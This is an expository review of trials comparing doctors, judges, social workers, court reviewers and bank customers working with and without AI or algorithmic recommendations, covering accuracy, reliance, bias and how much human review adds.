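A language model can explain its reasons and answer questions, unlike the AI in the X-ray experiment, which gave only probabilities. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 101 American physicians in April 2026. The cases came from questions that general practitioners and other non-specialists had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each physician wrote plans for six patients, using ordinary reference sources for two, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two.

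Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much they would help or harm. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and left out the harmful ones. A severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one. Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems working alone.

Wu and colleagues found that physicians often left out appropriate recommendations from the AI. Seventy-two physicians used the supplied assistant in 222 cases, sending it an average of 1.8 messages per case. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the original plans or the assistant's answers, so each had omitted things the other included.

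Some of the gap between physicians and AI may be due to differences in how they write. The grading software often counted an action as missing when a plan implied it but didn't state it, and many of the omissions concerned follow-up or advice to patients. A busy doctor may leave such things out of a written plan and still do them. However, the physicians had almost the same instructions as the models and were asked to be complete.

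In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tested an AI designed for collaboration in a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customised GPT model each assessed the case, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show whether the clinicians reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that they improved on the AI.

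In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from considering each question twice.

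This is an improvement over unaided physicians, as the researchers say, but their counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). The physicians corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors but replaced 67 of its right answers with wrong ones, so letting the AI's answers stand would have produced 36 more correct answers.

These trials followed one from 2024 in which Goh and colleagues gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through complex written cases. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of two points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations in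 the trial.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so the rows can't be compared directly, but the order is the same within each row. In the two newer trials, physicians with AI clearly outperformed those without it, and closed about 47% to 71% of the gap between physicians without AI and the AI alone. The models had improved since 2024, but the researchers also changed how physicians worked with them, for example by showing everyone the AI's answer instead of leaving them to ask for it. We can't tell which change led to the better results.

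Goh and colleagues also ran a trial in which 92 physicians decided what to do next for the patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about 119 seconds per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone in that trial either.

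### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors see few errors from an AI that is usually right, so researchers who want to study those errors often plant them. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

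Experience therefore gave some protection, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated most of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. The figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare them with correct suggestions rather than with no suggestions. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly without any suggestion, wrong suggestions lowered her accuracy by 40 percentage points and correct ones raised it by 20.

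In other experiments, AI advice made clinicians less accurate than they were without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations had this effect. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and pictures explaining the AI's prediction did not eliminate the harm.

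Wrong advice may influence doctors to a similar degree whether it comes from an AI or a person. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people but told some of the doctors that it came from an AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy in both groups. A hospital that replaced the AI with a human colleague's opinion might therefore face much the same problem.

Chanda and colleagues studied errors that their AI made by itself. When physicians had first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. When physicians had first answered incorrectly and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34.0% if they did not.

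Citations thus seem to make physicians more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. But the researchers did not randomize the citations, and a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. A trial that showed physicians the same wrong answer with and without citations could settle this.

Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice can't show whether human review makes decisions more accurate overall, because the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues, for example, set the error rate at 30%.

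### Members of the public with chatbots

Patients can also consult a language model without a doctor and decide for themselves whether to follow its advice. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Some participants used one of three language models, and others used any source they wanted, such as a search engine.

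Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than participants who used other sources.

In the conversations, participants often left out symptoms that the model needed, and sometimes failed to pick out the right suggestion from its reply. The models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the score the models got on their own is not a measure of any service that could be offered to patients at home, because they have no complete written description of the problem to give the model, and someone has to notice the symptoms and decide which ones to mention.

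### Written cases and patient care

The same difficulty affects most of the trials with doctors, because they use written cases, or vignettes, that already contain the results of a doctor's work. Someone has talked to the patient, examined them, chosen tests and written down what seemed relevant. A language model that scores 90% on such cases can interpret that record, but it may not be able to produce one. A hospital that let the model decide alone would still need people to collect the information, or a system that had been tested on collecting it.

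The cases also differ from a doctor's normal workload. Wu and colleagues used questions that had puzzled a generalist enough to ask a specialist, and they caution that the results may not apply to straightforward visits or to patients in hospital. A doctor may add less, or more, on the routine cases that such trials leave out. Most vignette trials also score written answers, and a higher score may not mean that patients recover more often.

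Doctors might also try less hard when no patient can be hurt. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by comparing their participants with the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. The two groups were about equally accurate, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. These results are reassuring about radiologists, who often read images remotely without meeting the patient, but less informative about doctors who would normally talk to the patient.

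*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations. To test whether doctors copied the chatbot's assessments, the researchers used a classifier to try to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. It did little better than chance, and the researchers concluded that doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's content. But the result could be the same if doctors had accepted conclusions they would have reached anyway, or if the classifier had missed a few copied errors.

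### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Researchers have tested AI on far more patients in breast screening than in diagnosis from written cases. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, so an AI can do some of the reading while a person still sees every image.

In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with support from AI. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the AI had marked as suspicious. The score therefore determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, but the radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

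Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, report that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. A stronger test is how many cancers appear between screenings, because these include the ones that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse.

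Radiologists kept more of the work in PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose to use viewing software with AI. The software labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist found nothing on a mammogram that the AI had rated as highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning and the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change or keep the assessment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women in both groups.

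PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and they may have used it more for some kinds of mammograms than others. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but can't rule out that these choices explain some of the difference. MASAI was randomised, which avoids this problem, but its result combines the effects of two changes. The radiologists shared the work differently, and they also saw the AI's marks.

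MASAI is good evidence that an AI can replace the second reader for most women, and PRAIM suggests that an AI warning can help readers catch something they missed. But neither study had an AI-alone arm, so they don't show what would happen if the AI also replaced the remaining reader.

### Eye screening without a reader

Some clinics already use AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if found too late. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year, without a doctor interpreting the photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested one such system on 900 people with diabetes in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The system detected 87.2% of those with more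 than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it that year.

Many patients never see an eye specialist, even though a specialist might be more accurate than AI. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone offered the AI examination had completed their examination, compared with 22% of those given a referral.

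A difference in attendance this large can matter more than a difference in accuracy. If 100 patients have the disease but only 22 see an eye doctor, a doctor who never makes a mistake finds 22 cases. If all 100 have an AI examination that detects 87% of cases, it finds 87. This comparison is rough because it combines figures from adults and young people, but the AI would have to be very inaccurate to find fewer cases than the doctor.

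The trial doesn't prove that removing the human reader brought patients in, because the AI group was also examined in a clinic they were already visiting, while the other group had to make a separate trip. A clinic could offer the same convenience by taking the photographs and sending them to a human reader elsewhere, but patients might have to wait for the result, and the clinic would need enough readers. Comparing that service with the AI would show how much of the benefit depends on letting the AI decide alone.

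## Courts, child protection, hiring and lending

If a radiologist misses a cancer, the cancer usually shows up later. A judge who wrongly detains a defendant gets no such evidence, because a defendant in jail can't show that he was safe to release. Lenders and employers likewise never find out which of the applicants they turned down would have repaid the loan or done the job well. To compare human review with an algorithm in these fields, researchers need a way to account for the missing outcomes.

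### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date or commit a new crime. Releasing all 100 could have led to anywhere from 12 cases of misconduct, if the other 20 had all behaved well, to 32, if they had all misbehaved. We therefore can't tell how an algorithm would have done if it had released ten of those 20. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

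Testing an algorithm only on released defendants can make it look better than it is. The judge may have detained some people because of something that isn't in the data, such as a threat to a witness. The released defendants are then safer than the detained ones with the same risk score.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can measure the effect of a risk score by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees it. They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then misbehaves, or demands bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Their method works even though nobody can observe which demands for bail were needless. The table gives invented results for two random groups of 1,000 defendants.

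| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and misbehaved | 100 | 95 |
| Released and behaved | 600 | 625 |
| Bail demanded | 300 | 280 |

Let N be the number of defendants in each group who would have behaved if released. N is unknown but about the same in both groups, because defendants were assigned to them at random. The judge demanded bail needlessly from N − 600 people without the score and from N − 625 with it. Counting the released defendants who misbehaved as well, the judge made N − 500 errors without the score and N − 530 with it. The score therefore prevented 30 errors, whatever N is.

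This method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a defendant learned in court that an algorithm had rated him high-risk, he might behave differently afterwards, and the comparison would no longer measure only the quality of the decision.

### A judge with and without a risk score

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature alone. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

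| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose release, algorithm chose bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose bail, algorithm chose release | 89 | 70 |

The judge agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 76% after seeing it. The Catalan prison records lack the first figure, the share of cases in which the official would have agreed anyway. If seeing the recommendation never led the judge to reject a choice they would otherwise have shared with the algorithm, it led them to adopt the algorithm's choice in about 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

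Seeing the recommendation did not measurably reduce the judge's errors for any of the three kinds of misconduct. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone, but the researchers could calculate the best and worst results it might have had. When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In the group where the judge did not see the recommendation, there were 195 defendants whom only the judge would release. If, for example, 20 of them went on to commit a violent crime, the algorithm would have been right about those 20 and wrong about the other 175, making 155 more errors than the judge. We don't know how the 89 defendants whom only the algorithm would release would have behaved, but even if the algorithm was right about all of them,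 it would still have made 66 more errors overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues also use outcomes from the other group to narrow the range of possible results.

In the study, the algorithm alone would have demanded bail needlessly more often than the judge. For violent crime, its overall error rate was also significantly higher. The judge's decisions were still better even if failing to foresee a violent crime was nearly three times as bad as demanding bail needlessly. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if needless bail was at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed date.

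These results may depend more on where the county set the algorithm's threshold than on how well the algorithm ranks defendants. The algorithm recommended bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge, deciding alone, demanded it from 25%. The county could have made the algorithm more lenient by changing the formula. Since only 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, releasing everyone would probably have produced fewer errors on that measure than either the algorithm or the judge. The measure also counts bail as a mistake when the algorithm recommended it because a defendant was likely to miss court.

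The same concern applies to another test. The researchers gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between release and bail. It also demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The model had no information beyond the inputs to the risk assessment, and the researchers did not adjust its threshold to match the judge's.

Raji and Liu warned that recommendations in some of this trial's cases might have influenced the single judge's decisions in others. An earlier analysis found no sign of this, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

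### Judges compared with an algorithm at the same release rate

A judge can override an algorithm because she wants to release more people or because she disagrees about which people are dangerous. To separate these reasons, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compare misconduct under the judge's decisions with what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 80% of her defendants, for example, they compare her decisions with releasing the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. Because the share released is the same, a difference in misconduct reflects a difference in who was released.

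One study covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for new crime. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

To estimate what detained defendants would have done, the researchers relied on the court assigning judges to cases almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, one judge releases 80% and sees misconduct from 14% of them, while another releases 90% and sees misconduct from 15%. Because both judges see similar defendants, the higher figure must come from the additional people the second judge releases. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% suggests that about 16% of the whole group would misbehave. The researchers repeated this for many risk scores, which let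 them match the algorithm's release rate to each judge's.

The estimates depend on how the line is extended, but several methods gave similar results. Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from zero, if all the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, to 98%, if all of them would have behaved well.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15% of the usual rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

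The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so they probably made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups were similar in age, politics and experience.

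A court that wanted to let only the better judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. The researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise to tell who did.

This finding seems to conflict with the one from Dane County, where the judge did better than the algorithm alone. The comparison at equal release rates probably explains part of it, because it ignores any advantage a judge gains by being more lenient. The decisions also differed. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the algorithm didn't know. Because every judge there had the algorithm's recommendation, the study can't show whether judges do better with it than without it.

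Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result in hiring, where Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who made more exceptions to hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires. These managers may have differed in other ways, such as having weaker applicants to choose from, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison based on random assignment.

### Pressure to follow or ignore a recommendation

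A recommendation can change a judge's decision without giving the judge new information about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, a judge may expect more criticism when a released defendant commits a crime if the algorithm had advised against release.

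Elections also seem to affect how judges use algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so following the algorithm more closely did not noticeably improve decisions.

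Such effects can be large in marginal cases yet change few decisions overall. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection

Social workers who screen reports of child abuse can read the new allegation, which gives them information their algorithms often lack. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county to test whether a risk score helps these workers. Each weekday, teams of about five workers decide which reported families an investigator should visit, and they choose about 30%. For a random group of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the predicted chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years.

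The algorithm calculated the score mainly from the family's past contact with child protection, which the workers could also look up, and did not use the new allegation. Over 17 months, the trial covered 4,681 children, and teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not an investigator visited them. Injury admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries and substance abuse, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by about 60% (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not planned that test.

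The evidence of a benefit is promising but not conclusive. The p-value for the main index is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also removed from the sample 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where workers did not use the tool. Excluding them is reasonable because the score could not have helped teams that didn't look at it, but changing the sample makes a borderline result less certain.

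The teams seem to have become better at choosing which children to visit. The reduction in harm did not come from carrying out more investigations or visiting more children with high scores. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, though this difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual level. Random assignment had made the two groups of children similar at the start, so lower harm among those not investigated suggests that the teams were sending investigators to more of the children in danger. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not.

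In the teams' notes, workers with access to the score more often mentioned custody or other children in the family and discussed timing, such as whether a concern was new. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in the notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. The trial did not test this explanation separately, and the score may also have helped just by reminding workers to consider the history.

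Letting the algorithm decide alone was illegal and impractical, so Grimon and Mills estimated how well it might have done. They concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and better than if the agency had required an investigation of every high-scoring child. This would be a case of synergy, but the estimate is weaker evidence than the trial because hospital records can't show what would have happened to a child if the decision had been different.

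The algorithm was also poorly equipped to decide alone. A child with no earlier reports might get a low score even if the new report clearly alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate, while a child with a long history might get a high score when the new allegation is not abuse or neglect. The score also predicts which children are at high risk, and an investigation may not help all of them equally. An algorithm that took the allegation into account and estimated the benefit of a visit would be harder for the workers to outperform.

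*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Their decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

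Both trials show that a score can help people protect children, but people used it differently in each. The Northampton supervisors concentrated help on the children with the highest scores, while the Colorado teams did not investigate the highest-scoring children more often.

### Checking debt cases in court

When someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the company that sued. Before granting one, the court must check that the company has met legal requirements, such as proving that it owns the debt. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

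In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) checked 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company. They found defects that should have prevented the judgment in 4% of the cases and inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount in 10%. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that shows whether a case meets each of seven requirements and quotes the relevant passages from the file.

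The researchers tested it with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. One randomly chosen group saw the assistant's recommendations and the other did not. Students with the assistant got 93.7% of requirements right on average, compared with 88.4% for students without it, and took about 26% less time.

The assistant alone was right 92.7% of the time. On Green and Chen's scale, where 1 means that people with an algorithm do as well as the algorithm alone, the students' gain was about 1.2. The students scored higher than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but this advantage was not statistically significant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations that they might have rejected on their own.

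Average accuracy is a poor measure here because most cases met most requirements. Each group made 1,428 decisions, and 89 of them involved real defects. Someone who approved everything without reading it would have been right 93.8% of the time, slightly more often than the students with the assistant. The counts of defects and false alarms in the table are calculated from the rates the researchers report for each requirement.

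| | Average accuracy | Defects caught, out of 89 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 88.4% | about 67 | about 143 |
| Students with the assistant | 93.7% | about 75 | about 76 |
| Approving everything | 93.8% | 0 | 0 |

The assistant therefore helped mainly by preventing false alarms. It also seems to have helped students catch more defects, but there were too few defects to be sure. Whether a court should prefer the students' decisions to the assistant's depends on how it weighs missed defects against false alarms. A missed defect can cost someone wages for a debt the company failed to prove, while a false alarm may only make the company resubmit its evidence.

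The students may have caught the assistant's mistakes because they could check its quotations quickly. They generally saved the most time on requirements that would otherwise have meant searching many pages, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. But the researchers did not test the assistant without quotations. Quotations may also mislead, since physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study often abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

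Court staff might benefit more or less than the students, because they know the work better but have less than half as much time. They also reject very few cases. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for the reasons the researchers checked, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court, which could show whether staff keep checking the assistant's answers once they are used to it.

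### Whether reviewers correct biased recommendations

The European Commission tested whether human reviewers would stop an algorithm from discriminating, with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as one built to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions, but not nationality bias.

Equal rates of agreement alone don't prove that the reviewers missed the discrimination, because they might have overridden the discriminatory system's most unfair decisions. But if they had been correcting gender discrimination this way, a fair AI would have removed much less gender bias.

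Discrimination can be hard to see in a single case. Suppose an AI recommends interviews for 60% of male applicants and 50% of equally qualified women. Most of the women it rejects have male counterparts whom it also rejects, so each rejection may look reasonable to a recruiter who reads one application at a time. She could discover the pattern only by comparing many applications or seeing the totals. An employer can check the totals without asking her to review each recommendation.

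Even when an AI's recommendations are fair, reviewers can add their own bias. Suppose a bank's AI recommends loans for 50 of 100 citizens and 50 of 100 equally creditworthy foreigners. If loan officers refuse two of the recommended citizens and ten of the recommended foreigners, they approve 48 citizens and only 40 foreigners. Such overrides could explain why the fair AI in the European Commission's experiment did not reduce nationality bias, though other explanations are possible. To find the source of such a gap, a bank needs to record both the AI's recommendation and the officer's final decision.

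Reviewers in courts and child protection have sometimes made less harsh or less unequal decisions than an algorithm would have made alone. In Dane County, following the algorithm alone would have led to needless bail requirements especially often for non-white defendants, but the judge overrode many of its bail recommendations. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills estimate that letting an algorithm decide alone would have led to disproportionate investigations of Hispanic and low-income children, and that workers' judgement limited this.

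The Colorado score also seems to have corrected a bias in the workers' own decisions. Without it, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, even after the researchers adjusted for risk. With the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no clear increase in harm. This result is uncertain because only about 170 children in the trial, fewer than 4%, were recorded as Black. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

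At one child-welfare agency, a technical glitch caused a risk tool to show incorrect scores to the staff who screened calls. Staff decisions generally moved closer to the tool's assessments after the agency introduced it, but staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores. Racial and socioeconomic disparities in their decisions were much smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone, but no smaller than before the agency had the tool.

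These workers had an advantage over a recruiter using a discriminatory AI, because a distorted score can conflict with the caller's account or the family's records, giving the worker a reason to doubt it in that case. The recruiter may find nothing in an applicant's file to cast doubt on a recommendation that slightly favours men over equally qualified women.

Organisations can test for this second kind of error before anyone uses the system. Worledge and colleagues replaced the defendants' names in 155 debt cases with names that suggest different races and genders, then ran their assistant on each version. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. The test changed only names, so it could miss discrimination based on other details, such as an address or a pattern of purchases.

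## Recipients: how people respond when they know a human was involved

Reviewers see an algorithm's recommendation and the file behind it, but the people who receive the decision usually see only the result and perhaps a sentence about who made it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that work on human oversight focuses on the judge, doctor or recruiter who uses the AI, but that it matters more whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and change it.

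Because people can ignore advice, researchers can measure their response by counting how often they follow it. When a decision is binding, researchers mostly have to ask people whether they find it fair. The savings-bank study first checked how good the advice was, then measured how often customers followed it.

### The bankers' advice

The loans the bankers assessed came from a set of 24. Yang and colleagues showed the bankers the network's risk class but not whether it recommended investing, so that the bankers would think about each case. Each banker could earn €10 if a randomly picked first recommendation was correct and another €10 if a randomly picked final one was correct. The bankers' recommendations matched the network's in 58.5% of cases before they saw its risk class and in 70% afterwards.

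On average, the bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the network's. Chance could explain this difference (p = 0.23), and Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. But the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points worse to 2 points better, so the bankers may have reduced accuracy by enough to matter to a bank.

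About 11 bankers had assessed each loan. The researchers gave customers the most common answer but told them it came from one banker who had worked with an AI. The bank had insisted that everyone in the same group get the same advice. Taking the most common answer removes many individual mistakes, so customers may have received better advice than a randomly chosen banker would have given them.

The advice on two loans was strange. Customers read that the risk of default was high and that they should invest anyway, although the loans paid only about 8% and 10% interest. The researchers may have chosen the most common risk class and the most common recommendation separately, in which case perhaps no banker gave exactly the advice that customers saw.

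### The customers' decisions

In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers in two of the bank's branches. Yang and colleagues excluded seven who gave the same answer for every loan, which left 130. For each of the ten loans, a customer had €100 to invest or keep. Customers decided on all ten loans, saw the advice, and then decided again. At least one customer in ten would receive the actual proceeds of one of their decisions.

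The researchers randomly varied what customers read about the source of the advice. Forty-five read that it came from an AI, 42 from a banker who had worked with an AI and had the final say, and 43 from a banker, with no mention of an AI. The last two groups got the same advice.

For four loans, the AI and the bankers gave the same risk class and recommendation, so only the description of the adviser differed between the groups. The table shows how often customers' decisions matched the advice.

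| | Before seeing the advice | After seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Told that it came from an AI | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Told that it came from a banker with an AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

After seeing the advice, customers who had read about a banker agreed with it 10.9 percentage points more often than those who had read only about an AI. The AI's advice did not raise agreement on these four loans, though some customers may have switched towards it while others switched away. Across all ten loans and all three groups, agreement rose from 52% to 67%, so customers did not ignore advice in general.

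Yang and colleagues' simplest test of the 10.9-point difference (p < 0.05) treats 348 decisions as independent, although 87 customers made four each. Sele and Chugunova's test of uptake has the same problem, but Yang and colleagues also ran a regression that allows for repeated decisions by the same customer and adjusts for differences such as age. The regression estimated a difference of 13.6 points for the same four loans (p < 0.01), so the result does not depend on the simpler test.

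The main estimate uses all ten loans and is slightly larger, at 15.5 points, but nearly all its information about the adviser's effect still comes from the same four loans. The regression separates the effect of the adviser from the effect of the advice by using a separate baseline for each combination of loan and advice. On the other six loans, the two groups saw different advice, so they have no shared baseline from which to measure the adviser's effect. Those loans mainly help with the adjustments for customers' characteristics.

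Customers in the banker-with-AI group also read two assurances that the AI group did not: that the banker could combine expertise with the AI's information to give a more accurate assessment, and that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead them. The field experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the banker's involvement from the effect of these assurances.

### A second experiment online

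To remove these differences, Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment in the summer of 2024 with 100 German-speaking participants and analyzed the responses of 87. Participants saw the same ten loans and could earn a bonus from one of their decisions. Everyone received the bankers' advice, but half read that it came from an AI and half that it came from a banker who had used one. The two descriptions were about the same length, and the researchers told both groups that the advice was right in about 70% of cases.

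Final decisions matched the advice 71% of the time in the banker group and 65% in the AI group (p = 0.08). After adjustment for participants' characteristics and first decisions, the difference was 7.1 points and statistically significant, which makes it more likely that mentioning a banker increases reliance. The effect was about half as large as at the bank, perhaps because the descriptions no longer favoured the banker or because participants were not sitting in a branch of their own bank. The two estimates may also differ by chance (p = 0.14).

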